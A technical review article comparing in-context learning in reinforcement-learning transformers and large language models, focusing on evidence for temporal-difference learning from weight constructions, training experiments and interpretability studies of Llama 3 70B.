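# In-context learning mechanisms in reinforcement-learning transformers and in language models

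## Two kinds of transformer that learn without changing their weights

A neural network learns in context when it improves at a task using only information in its input, without changing its weights. Large language models are the best-known example. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, describe a prompt that lists a dozen sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label, with "bar" after complaints and "foo" after descriptions of pleasant evenings. When the prompt ends with another complaint, the model answers "bar". Its training data never gave "bar" that meaning, so the model must have learned the rule from the prompt.

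Another case comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Such an agent normally learns by changing its weights, but some networks can learn without changing them. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tested one such network on tasks such as Dark Room, a 9-by-9 grid in which the agent receives its own coordinates and earns a reward only on a hidden goal square. The network got better at new tasks by using the record of its own earlier attempts. This is in-context reinforcement learning, in which a network takes states, actions and rewards as input and must predict values or choose good actions.

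In both cases the network is usually a transformer, and a history in the input improves its next output. It is much less clear that the two kinds of network do this by the same computation. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, treat the two as distinct areas of research, because language models typically learn in context from labelled examples and not from rewards. By contrast, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, put in-context reinforcement learning and tool-using language models into a single framework.

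### Layers, attention and the residual stream

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. For a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one. For an RL transformer, a token often holds a whole step of experience. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes designs that pack a state, an action, a reward and the next state into a single token. A context token is a position in the input that holds past evidence, either one such step or the label of one example. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them.

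Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block adds its result to the vector at a position instead of overwriting it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, but whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a prediction. In a language model, this is a probability for every possible next token, and in an RL transformer, it is a probability for each action, or a single number if the task is to predict a value.

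The feed-forward block works on one position at a time, so information can move between positions only through attention. An attention block contains several heads that work side by side, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what each one computes. From the residual stream at the current position $i$, a head forms a query vector $q_i$. From every position $j$ up to and including the current one, it forms a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. (This "value" has nothing to do with value in reinforcement learning; the clash of names is unfortunate.) The head scores the query against each key, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

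$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that maps the result to a vector that can be added to the residual stream. The queries and keys determine which positions a head attends to, and the value vectors determine what information it takes from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable.

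Attention makes lookup easy. If the query matches one key far better than the rest, nearly all the weight falls on that position, and the head in effect copies its contents. Answering by matching the current query against stored context tokens and copying their contents is called retrieval. If the weights are spread out, the same formula averages over many past positions, which is closer to the arithmetic a learning rule needs. So we cannot tell which of the two a network does just from knowing that it is a transformer.

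### Value and the temporal-difference update

In a reinforcement-learning task the agent is at each step in some state $s$, such as a square of the grid. It takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$, which is a number, and arrives in a next state $s'$. Its policy $\pi$ is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is then the discounted sum of future rewards that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy:

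$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots \mid S_0 = s\right]$$

Policy evaluation means estimating this function for a given policy, and control means finding a good policy. Moeini and colleagues call policy evaluation the foundation of control because an agent that knows the values under its current policy can compute a better policy.

One way to estimate a value is to play on to the end many times and average the returns. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait that long. After a single step it compares the old value estimate $V(s)$ with a newer one that combines the reward just received with the value estimate of the next state. The difference is the TD error $\delta$, and the update moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the newer one:

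$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Suppose the agent's estimate for its current square is 2 and its estimate for the next square is 5. It moves, and the reward is 1. With a discount of 0.9, the newer estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the TD error is 5.5 − 2 = 3.5. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, the estimate for the first square rises from 2 to 2.35.

The 5 in this sum is also an estimate, and may be a bad one. Updating one value estimate from another is called bootstrapping, and it distinguishes TD learning from averaging observed returns. Over many steps, bootstrapping spreads information about a reward backwards from the square that gives it to the squares that lead there.

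The rule comes in several versions. Wang and colleagues write the value estimate as a weighted sum of features of the state, $V(s) = w^\top\phi(s)$, and the update then changes the weights: $w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\,\phi(s)$. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state and assumes that the agent will take the best action next:

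$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

All of them contain the quantity $\delta$, so people who suspect that a network is doing TD learning usually start by looking for something inside it that correlates with $\delta$.

### How researchers make an RL transformer

Such a network learns at two levels, which Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, call the outer loop and the inner loop. In the outer loop, training changes the weights over many tasks. The inner loop is whatever the trained network does with the history of one new task, with its weights fixed. The dispute over mechanisms concerns the inner loop. The two loops are easy to confuse because TD learning can occur in either. Wang and colleagues use it to train their transformer, and they argue that the trained transformer also carries it out in its forward pass, the single run from input to output.

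RL-squared, from *RL²* by Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), is the oldest of the main recipes. During training, the network plays several episodes of a randomly drawn task, and its inputs are the states, its own actions, the rewards and a flag at the end of each episode. Its memory carries over between episodes and is cleared when the task changes. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the whole series of episodes, so training favours early exploration when it leads to more reward later. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as slow learning in the weights and fast learning in the activations.

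Duan and colleagues used a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one step at a time, rather than a transformer. They tested it on bandits, tasks with a single state where each action ("arm") pays off with its own unknown probability. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network earned 83.5 on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method with optimality guarantees. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned less than the index, 438.9 compared with 463.7. When they trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins index, it matched the index's performance. The network could evidently represent the better strategy, but training in the outer loop had not produced it. Laskin and colleagues later ran RL-squared with a transformer on a similar bandit and found no general advantage over the recurrent version.

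Algorithm distillation trains a transformer by imitation instead of reward. The training data come from running an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saving each complete learning history, from the first poor attempts to competent play. The transformer learns to predict the next action from the preceding history, with a context long enough to span several episodes. Because the actions in these histories keep improving, a network that predicts them accurately has to produce a slightly better policy than the one in its context. A comparison network that imitated only expert play did poorly on the bandit test. However, *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) points out that collecting enough histories can mean training thousands of RL algorithms.

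*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the decision-pretrained transformer, which is trained to predict optimal actions instead of learning histories. Its input is a set of recorded steps from a task plus one query state, and its training target is the optimal action in that state. When the recorded steps give little evidence about the task, the network's best prediction spreads probability over several actions. Sampling from that distribution produces exploration on a par with hand-designed bandit algorithms, although exploration is not part of the training target. Lee and colleagues prove that under some conditions the result is equivalent to posterior sampling, in which an agent draws one guess about the task in proportion to its probability and acts optimally for that guess. Fang and Rajan trained their maze-navigating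 transformer this way.

How surprising a given mechanism would be depends on how the transformer was trained. Moeini and colleagues classify algorithm distillation and decision pretraining as supervised pretraining, and RL-squared as reinforcement pretraining. Wang and colleagues argue that a network trained to imitate an RL algorithm can be expected to contain one, whereas reinforcement pretraining doesn't constrain how the network obtains reward. They use reinforcement pretraining themselves, but their transformer predicts values instead of choosing actions. Moeini and colleagues also report a simpler hypothesis about the early networks, that such a network might only identify which training task the new one resembles and then act as if it were that task.

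### How language models come to learn in context

Language model pretraining uses no tasks or rewards. It adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token in a very large body of text, given the tokens before it. In-context learning is a by-product of this training. The loss has no term for it, but text contains many patterns that are easier to predict after they have appeared once or twice.

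Most deployed models then also go through reinforcement learning, which makes the two kinds of network less distinct. According to Wu and colleagues, the usual choices are outcome rewards, which score the final result, and process rewards, which score the steps along the way. Gao and Gao worked mainly with base models, which have only been pretrained, but Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, ran many of their experiments on versions of Qwen-2.5 that had received reinforcement learning after pretraining. A value-like signal in one of those versions could come from the pretraining text or from the rewards.

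The two kinds of transformer also differ in size. Most work on in-context reinforcement learning uses small models trained from scratch in games or robotics, as *Reward Is Enough* (2025) notes. Fang and Rajan's transformer has three layers, while Llama 3 70B, the language model Demircan and colleagues studied, has 80.

### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. Xu and colleagues trained a two-layer probe to predict from a language model's hidden state whether its answer would be correct. They trained the probe with TD learning, which doesn't show that the language model uses TD learning.

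Ablation removes a component's output to test whether the network's behaviour depends on that component. Xu and colleagues set the chosen activations to zero. Gao and Gao replace a head's output with its average over many prompts, which disrupts the network less, because zeroing can put it in a state that never arises in normal use.

In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and measure how far the output moves toward that of the first run. This shows whether the activation carries the difference between the inputs. Gao and Gao build pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one place, where the change turns a complaint into a compliment.

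A sparse autoencoder is useful when nobody knows where in the residual stream to look. In Llama 3 70B each token's vector has 8,192 numbers, and a single concept may be smeared across many of them. The autoencoder learns to rewrite the vector as a combination of a few features, under a loss that penalises both poor reconstruction and large feature activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \tilde h \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert f \rVert_1^2$$

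Here $h$ is the original vector, $\tilde h$ is the reconstruction, $f$ is the list of feature activations, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss penalises using many features. The method can show that the activations contain a separable signal that tracks a quantity of interest. Demircan and colleagues compared such features with the TD errors of a Q-learning model, then ablated the ones that matched by switching them off.

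### What "the same mechanism" could mean

Two networks do the same thing in the weakest sense if they have the same input-output behaviour. For example, in a corridor with no randomness, where the agent always walks to the end, TD learning run for long enough gives every square the same value as plain averaging of returns, so a network that did either would output the same numbers. Wu and colleagues note that their own behavioural tests find the closest match among a list of candidate algorithms, but do not identify a unique internal one.

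Two networks run the same algorithm if they carry out the same steps on the same kinds of intermediate quantity. In the corridor, the two networks would run different algorithms, because only the TD network would hold value estimates and use them to revise one another. We can call the claim that RL transformers and language models run the same algorithm a shared algorithmic account. Such an account is more informative when it describes the steps in more detail. An account that describes both only as combining past evidence through attention explains very little, because practically any transformer does this.

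In the strictest sense, two networks have the same mechanism only if corresponding heads or neurons do corresponding jobs. Networks can share an algorithm without meeting this standard. Gao and Gao found the same computation in three language models from different developers, carried out by different heads in each.

Researchers now disagree mostly about which algorithm the transformers run, and they hold three positions. The first is that both kinds of transformer run temporal-difference learning. Wang and colleagues argue this for transformers trained on value prediction, and Demircan and colleagues argue it for Llama 3 70B. The second is that both kinds retrieve from a memory held in the context. Gao and Gao describe in-context learning in language models as a lookup over label tokens, and Fang and Rajan describe a maze-trained transformer that stores intermediate results in its context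 tokens and reads them when choosing an action. The third is that the mechanism depends on how each transformer was trained. The evidence for this comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that different rewards led transformers to different decision rules.

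## Temporal-difference learning in transformers trained on reinforcement-learning tasks

The best evidence that RL transformers run TD learning comes from small networks trained to predict values. Wang and colleagues chose weights by hand that make each layer of a transformer perform exactly one TD update. They then trained a transformer from random weights on value prediction, and it learned nearly the same weights.

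Constructed weights show that an architecture can run an algorithm, but on their own they are weak evidence that a trained network does, because one architecture can usually run many algorithms. Finding the algorithm in learned weights shows that the network runs it after a particular kind of training. Wang and colleagues also constructed weights for TD(λ), which spreads each error over recently visited states, and for average-reward TD, which has no discount, but they leave open whether training ever produces these weights.

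### How one layer performs one update

The transformer in the construction has attention blocks but no feed-forward blocks. Its attention is linear, which means that it leaves out the softmax, so attention weights can be negative and need not sum to one. The input is a matrix with one column per token:

$$Z_0=\begin{bmatrix}\phi_0&\cdots&\phi_{n-1}&\phi_q\\ \gamma\phi_1&\cdots&\gamma\phi_n&0\\ R_1&\cdots&R_n&0\end{bmatrix}$$

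Each of the first $n$ columns is a context token for one observed step. It contains the features of the state, the features of the next state multiplied by the discount, and the reward. The last column is the query, the state whose value the network has to predict, and it contains only that state's features. Each layer adds an attention output to this matrix:

$$Z_{l+1}=Z_l+\frac{1}{n}\,P Z_l M\,(Z_l^\top Q Z_l)$$

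The mask $M$ stops tokens from reading the query column. $Q$ determines how strongly one token attends to another, and $P$ determines what a token copies and where it puts the result. Wang and colleagues set them to

$$P=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{bmatrix}-C^\top&C^\top&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

where the rows and columns of blocks match the three parts of a token, and $C$ is a matrix that sets the step size. Because $P$ has a single non-zero entry, a layer reads and writes only the bottom row, the one that starts out holding the rewards. The features above it never change.

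When $C$ is the identity matrix, $Q$ makes the token for step $j$ attend to the token for step $i$ with weight $\phi_i^\top(\gamma\phi_{j+1}-\phi_j)$. Suppose the features are one-hot, so each state's vector has a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. Then, for steps that change state, the weight is $\gamma$ if step $i$ starts where step $j$ ends, −1 if both steps start in the same state, and 0 otherwise.

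Wang and colleagues prove that after $l$ layers the network's prediction is $w_l^\top\phi_q$, where $w_0=0$ and

$$w_{l+1}=w_l+\frac{1}{n}\,C\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\big(R_{j+1}+\gamma w_l^\top\phi_{j+1}-w_l^\top\phi_j\big)\,\phi_j$$

The bracketed term is the TD error for one step. The whole expression is the ordinary TD update averaged over every step in the context, with successive updates made across layers instead of over time.

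The bottom row of each context token holds the current TD error of that token's step, and the vector $w_l$ appears nowhere in the network. Before the first layer, every value estimate is zero, so each step's TD error equals its reward, which is what the bottom row holds. If the row holds the correct TD errors at one layer, it also holds them at the next. The token for step $j$ sums these errors over all the context tokens, using the attention weights above, and the result is $\Delta w^\top(\gamma\phi_{j+1}-\phi_j)$, where $\Delta w$ is the change that the TD update makes to $w$. Since the TD error of that step is $R_{j+1}+w^\top(\gamma\phi_{j+1}-\phi_j)$, this sum is exactly the amount by which the error changes when $w$ changes by $\Delta w$.

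The query has no reward and no next state, so its entry is $-w_l^\top\phi_q$, and flipping the sign at the end gives the value estimate. Such a network would contain TD errors at the context tokens and a value estimate only at the query.

When a 15-layer transformer with hand-set weights of this kind predicted values on 300 random tasks, its error fell as the context grew. The tasks had different rewards, transitions and policies, so the fixed weights could not have stored the answers.

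### A two-state example

Suppose state A leads to state B with reward 0, and B ends the episode with reward 1. With a discount of 0.9, the true values are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. The context has one token for each step, the features are one-hot, and $C$ is the identity. Each layer averages over the two steps, so it moves each state's value estimate by half of that state's TD error.

| | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | TD error at A's token | TD error at B's token |
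|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| After layer 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| After layer 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.3375 | 0.125 |

In the first layer, B's estimate rises to 0.5. A's estimate stays at zero because the step out of A earned no reward and led to a state whose estimate was still zero, which left no error to correct. The same layer also changes the error at A's token. That token attends with weight 0.9 to B's token, where the error is 1, and after averaging, its own error entry rises by 0.45. The second layer then raises A's estimate by half of that, to 0.225.

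A's estimate changes one layer after B's because the reward can affect it only through B's estimate. In a long corridor with a reward only at the end, value would move back one square per layer, so a state ten steps from the reward would keep an estimate of zero until the tenth layer. A network that averaged observed returns would not have this delay. The return from A was 0.9, so with the same step size, A's estimate would be 0.45 after the first layer.

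### What training produces

To test whether a network would learn these weights on its own, Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer linear transformer whose layers all share one $P$ and one $Q$. The tasks were random versions of Boyan's chain, a row of states that reinforcement-learning researchers have long used to test algorithms. Each task had its own transition probabilities, rewards and state features. They used an ordinary TD loss for the outer loop, applied to the network's predictions.

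With four features per state, $P$ and $Q$ are nine-by-nine matrices, and training could change all 162 entries. After 4,000 tasks, only the bottom-right entry of $P$ was far from zero. In $Q$, the top-left block was close to the negative identity, the block beside it was close to the identity, and the other entries were close to zero. Up to an overall scale, these matrices match the construction with $C$ equal to the identity. The comparison has to allow for scale because the network multiplies $P$ and $Q$ together, so scaling one up and the other down by the same factor doesn't change the result. The values are averages over 30 random seeds. Wang and colleagues report the same outcome when each layer has its own weights, and when the tasks come from CartPole, a simulation of a pole balanced on a moving cart.

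The transformer could instead have learned residual gradient, a close relative of TD that also takes into account how a change in $w$ alters the estimate for the next state. Its update moves $w$ along $\phi_j-\gamma\phi_{j+1}$ instead of $\phi_j$. The same transformer can run residual gradient if two more blocks of $Q$ are non-zero, but those blocks stayed near zero in training. Wang and colleagues note that human researchers also settled on TD, since it usually works better than the simple form of residual gradient.

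In-context TD did not appear when the tasks were too easy. If every task had the same transition probabilities and starting distribution, or the same features, the trained weights did not match the construction. This is probably because the network could store what the tasks had in common in its weights and did not need a general method. So even in this very favourable setting, the algorithm the network learns depends on the training distribution.

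### Why training would end at these weights

Wang and colleagues give a partial explanation for a one-layer network using an invariant set, a set of weights that the expected training update never leaves if it starts there. In this set, $P$ has its single non-zero entry and $Q$ contains two copies of the identity, scaled by $c$ and $c'$. The theorem assumes that the features are independent of the task's dynamics, and that shuffling them or flipping their signs leaves their distribution unchanged. Random features centred on zero satisfy this.

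The theorem does not show that training ever enters the set. The set also contains weights that do not run TD, because running TD requires $c'=0$. With any other $c'$, the query also collects rewards from steps that lead into the query state.

The theorem is restricted to one layer, so it does not cover bootstrapping, the most distinctive part of TD learning. Because the first TD update starts from estimates of zero, a one-layer network has no earlier estimates to bootstrap from and only adds up the immediate rewards of steps that start in the query state. This is why Wang and colleagues can remove the second block of $Q$ in the one-layer case and still get a correct first TD step, and their one-layer networks did learn to do without it.

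Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study networks with many layers. Their prompt lists every state once, with one-hot features and the exact expected features of the next state, so it contains no sampling noise. They prove that with the weights that implement TD, the prediction error shrinks at least as fast as $\gamma^L$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $L$ is the number of layers. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 30 layers, the error is at most about 4% of the largest state value.

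They then prove that the TD weights globally minimise a pretraining loss as the depth grows without limit. The loss is the size of the expected training update, so when it is zero, training does not change the weights on average. The proof applies to networks whose layers share their weights and in which most entries of $P$ and $Q$ are fixed at zero. This result is stronger than the invariant set, but it does not show that training reaches the TD weights. It also cannot explain why a network would learn TD rather than another method that reaches the right answer, because any weights that output exact values also make the expected update zero.

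The experiments in the same paper address a possible confound in the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues had trained their transformer with TD, which might be why it learned to implement TD. Wang, Chandra and Zhang trained one set of 30-layer networks with TD and another with Monte Carlo, which uses the observed return as its target and does not bootstrap. Each run used 20,000 random chains, and they repeated each experiment 20 times. Both methods produced the TD weights, with similar residual noise in the matrices. Networks trained without bootstrapping still learned to bootstrap in context, which is good evidence that TD emerged as a solution to the prediction problem rather than as a by-product of the training method.

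### Softmax attention

All of these proofs use linear attention. Standard transformers use softmax, whose weights are always positive, so a head cannot add the number at one position while subtracting the number at another, as the construction above requires. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, get round this by storing more in each token. Besides the reward, every context token holds a value estimate for its own state and a discounted estimate for the next one. An attention head combines the three numbers into a TD error $\delta_k$ as it reads the token, and each layer then performs an update that they call weighted softmax TD:

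$$v_{l+1}(s)=v_l(s)+\sum_{k=1}^{n}K(S_{k-1},s)\,\delta_k$$

Here $K$ is the attention weight, which is larger when step $k$ starts in a state with features similar to those of $s$. A second head performs the same calculation and shifts the result back by one position to keep the stored estimates of next states up to date. In the linear network, a context token holds a TD error and no value estimate, whereas in the network from *Beyond Linear Attention* it holds value estimates, and the TD error exists only while a head is reading them. Probes should therefore find different quantities in the two networks even though both run TD, and a probe trained on one may not work on the other.

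Xie and colleagues prove that the error shrinks geometrically with depth, down to a floor that depends on the length of the context. The proof requires each state to place more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of its attention on steps that start in that same state, which is more than 95% for a discount of 0.9. Attention this concentrated is nearly a lookup, so finding that a network looks up matching states would not be evidence against TD. Distinguishing TD from a simple lookup requires checking whether the tokens the network finds hold fixed records or estimates that change from layer to layer.

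The paper also proves that these weights minimise the same kind of pretraining loss, in a limit where the context grows first and then the depth. Its evidence that training reaches them is weaker than in the linear case. Xie and colleagues used five seeds and fixed some of the weights in the three-layer networks, which prevented the networks from overwriting features or rewards. The learned weights have the right signs, positive for the reward and the next estimate and negative for the current estimate. But the matrices in the paper come from the checkpoint that best matched the construction, so they show that training passes close to the TD weights but not that it settles there.

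*Beyond Linear Attention* and *One for All* (2026) both treat attention as a measure of similarity between states. *One for All* proves that a single fixed set of weights in a non-linear transformer can perform one similarity-weighted TD update per layer on any new task. The theorem shows that such weights exist but does not describe how training would find them.

### Generated tokens in place of layers

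If each layer performs one update, a transformer with few layers can bootstrap only a few steps back. Chain of thought, in which a model generates intermediate results and then reads them as further input, removes this limit. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, study a single layer of linear attention whose prompt ends with a token containing the current weight vector $w$. The layer computes the next $w$ and appends it as a new token, which is a vector of numbers rather than a word as in a language model's chain of thought. With the layer's constructed weights, each new token is the result of exactly one more batch TD update.

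Xie and colleagues prove that the error falls geometrically with the number of generated tokens until it reaches a floor roughly proportional to one over the context length, because more computation cannot make up for missing data. They also prove that the constructed weights minimise a pretraining loss as the number of generated tokens goes to infinity, again for networks with most entries fixed at zero.

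In the experiments, every entry of $P$ and $Q$ was free, and training used 5,000 random chains with 16 generated tokens each time. Averaged over ten seeds, only the blocks that the construction requires grew during training. Like the original result, this is direct evidence that training reaches TD weights in a small linear network, though there is no proof that it must.

### From predicting values to choosing actions

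A more serious gap is that all of these networks evaluate a fixed policy, whereas in-context reinforcement learning usually means control. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) constructs weights with which a single layer of linear attention can implement two control methods, SARSA and actor-critic. SARSA applies the TD rule to state-action pairs and bootstraps from the action the agent actually took next. Actor-critic keeps a value estimate and a separate policy, and uses the same TD error to adjust both.

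The transformer takes a short history and the current parameters as input and outputs updated parameters. Ordinary code outside the network then uses the updated parameters to choose actions, collects more history and calls the network again.

Liang and Lai calculated the correct SARSA or actor-critic update for each history and trained the network to match it, penalising any difference. They prove that gradient training converges exponentially fast to the constructed weights if it starts close enough to them and the training tasks are varied enough. They describe this as the first convergence guarantee for in-context reinforcement learning. Earlier theorems did not show that training moves towards the right weights, even from nearby. The guarantee applies only to a network trained to imitate the algorithm, which Wang and colleagues regard as the less surprising case.

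The experiments went beyond the proof. Networks that started with small random weights in the relevant blocks recovered the constructed pattern almost perfectly after 5,000 training tasks. On 100 new tasks, each with nine states and four actions, they closely tracked their teachers and approached the return of the best possible policy. The trained SARSA network also found the shortest safe path in a cliff-walking task unlike those it was trained on.

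When Liang and Lai replaced linear attention with a single softmax head, the network did not match its teacher. They had also calculated part of the actor-critic algorithm beforehand and included the result in the prompt. This was the direction in which the policy's parameters should move to make the chosen action more likely. When they supplied the raw policy features instead, the network no longer recovered the exact policy update.

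SARSA learns about the policy that collected the data, whereas Q-learning can use data from a poor policy to learn a better one. It does this by bootstrapping from the best next action, even if the agent took a different one. In *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026) split Q-learning between two layers. A softmax layer puts most of its weight on the next action with the highest estimated value, and a linear layer then performs the TD update. The softmax approximates a maximum more closely as its temperature $\tau$ falls, and the computation becomes ordinary Q-learning as $\tau$ approaches zero.

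Mo and colleagues also trained by imitation, using 46.4 million tasks per model and five seeds. The networks learned the predicted weights, including the part that selects the next action, although the loss applied only to the final output. Their greedy choices almost always matched Q-learning's. However, a fixed mask marked which tokens held the candidate actions for each step's token, so the networks did not have to learn to find them.

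The accompanying theorem again proves convergence only from nearby weights, and only when six blocks of the matrices are free to change. In the worst case, the number of training steps grows as $\tau^{-5}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, so halving the temperature can make training 32 times as long. With a fixed training budget, the experiments also recovered the weights less accurately at low temperatures. Exact Q-learning may therefore be much harder to learn than a soft version of it, even when the right weights exist.

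These papers remove the simplifications one at a time. The softmax network predicts values but does not choose actions. The networks for SARSA, actor-critic and Q-learning use linear attention for the update itself and learn it from a teacher. None of the results covers a standard transformer, with softmax attention and feed-forward blocks, that learns from rewards to choose actions and works out from the raw history what to store.

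TD might still appear in such a network, because in value prediction it emerged with two outer-loop algorithms and on two kinds of task, both in networks that stacked layers and in networks that generated tokens. It also uses limited data efficiently when many short experiences overlap.

Most in-context RL transformers may be too shallow to implement temporal-difference learning, because a network that performs one update per layer needs about as many layers as there are steps between a state and its reward. Networks trained for control also only have to choose the right action, which they may be able to do without estimating any values. Fang and Rajan's three-layer maze transformer seems to do this, since its activations contain no usable gradient of values leading to the goal.

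## Temporal-difference signals in language models

Demircan and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B three tasks, each with the whole history written out as text in the prompt, and found features in it that rise and fall with the TD errors of a Q-learning model. When they switched these features off, Llama did worse at the tasks. A language model's pretraining loss contains no states, rewards or values, so there is no obvious reason for the model to compute TD errors.

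### A choice whose reward comes later

In the two-step task, Llama picks left or right, is shown an apple or an orange, then picks left or right again. Only the second pick earns points, and the same picks always lead to the same result. Demircan and colleagues ran the task 100 times, with 30 episodes per run. Actions in the first seven episodes were random, to give Llama experience to learn from. Llama 3 70B scored well above chance and often found the best pair of actions. The 8-billion-parameter version scored at about chance.

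They then fitted several simple learners to Llama's choices. Suppose the best reward behind the apple is 9 and the best behind the orange is 6. A Q-learner with a discount of 0.99 learns to value a first pick that leads to the apple at 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 and one that leads to the orange at 5.94. A myopic learner, the same model with a discount of zero, values both at zero and can only guess. If the Q-learner fits Llama's choices better, Llama takes later rewards into account.

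The measure of fit was the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the choices Llama made. Q-learning scored 2,729 and the myopic learner 2,864, a small but statistically reliable difference (p = 0.001). Over several thousand choices, this means Q-learning gave a typical choice a probability only 2% or 3% higher in relative terms. A model that only repeats frequent actions scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing.

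To look for TD errors inside Llama, Demircan and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of its 80 layers, using the residual stream at the token just before each action. The training data included versions of the task in which the rewards or transitions changed halfway through, because sudden changes produce large TD errors. The feature that correlated best with the TD error, at 0.58, was in layer 34. Like the TD error, it jumped when an unexpected state or reward appeared, so it does not just track position in the prompt.

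A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variance. It is also the highest of many correlations, so it probably overstates the match somewhat. Demircan and colleagues also chose to average the Q-learning model's TD error over the last four steps, partly because this setting fitted Llama's activations well.

The ablation is stronger evidence. Before each choice, the researchers replaced the residual stream at layer 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, setting the TD-like feature to zero. Llama earned less, and its choices looked less like those of a Q-learner. When the researchers instead multiplied the feature by −10, features in later layers matched TD errors and Q-values (the value estimates for each action) much less closely, so later layers depend on this feature.

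As a control, they switched off the feature in layer 34 that correlated least with the TD error, and Llama's choices became no less like Q-learning. The control is needed because an autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact, and the errors could impair the model whichever feature is switched off. But the least correlated feature may be rarely or weakly active, in which case removing it would change little. A better control would remove a feature that is unrelated to the TD error but similar in strength to the TD feature.

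### Predicting the moves of another agent

In the second task, Llama predicted another agent's actions instead of choosing its own. Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learning agents to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal in a 5-by-5 grid, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. They gave Llama each agent's history as text and measured the probability it assigned to the agent's next move.

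Llama's predictions of the agent's moves improved as the history grew. To test whether Llama was using the rewards or only picking up the agent's habits, Demircan and colleagues kept the moves the same and replaced the rewards with random ones. Llama then predicted the moves less well, so it was using the rewards. Removing the rewards also made its later predictions worse, and swapping their signs had a smaller effect.

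The features in this task correlated more strongly with the TD errors of the agent shown to Llama. Demircan and colleagues picked four features from different layers, all from layer 40 onwards, with correlations of at least 0.75. Switching off all four made Llama's predictions clearly worse, while switching off the least correlated features in the same layers had very little effect.

The high correlations are limited evidence that the features encode TD error. In this task the Q-learning model smooths its TD error by averaging it over the agent's whole history. The smoothed error shrinks as the agent learns, so it may resemble many other slow trends in a long prompt, such as the agent's routes becoming shorter and more regular. Features also correlated highly with the errors of the myopic learner. The ablation shows that the four features help Llama predict the moves, but they could do so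 by tracking the agent's progress rather than TD error.

### Testing a simple lookup

A reviewer suggested that Llama might do something much simpler and repeat its actions from the best episode so far. Demircan and colleagues implemented this strategy as a look-up model. In any state, the model favours the action taken there in the highest-scoring episode, or chooses at random if that episode never visited the state.

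Q-learning fitted Llama's choices better than the look-up model in the two-step task. In the 5-by-5 grid, Q-learning and the look-up model made almost the same predictions, because every episode started from the same square and the agent settled into one route. Demircan and colleagues therefore used a 7-by-7 grid with a random starting square in each episode. In that grid, the look-up model did no better than chance, while Llama still learned to predict the agent's moves. Llama's features also matched Q-values better than they matched the look-up model's values, and the difference was larger in the 7-by-7 grid.

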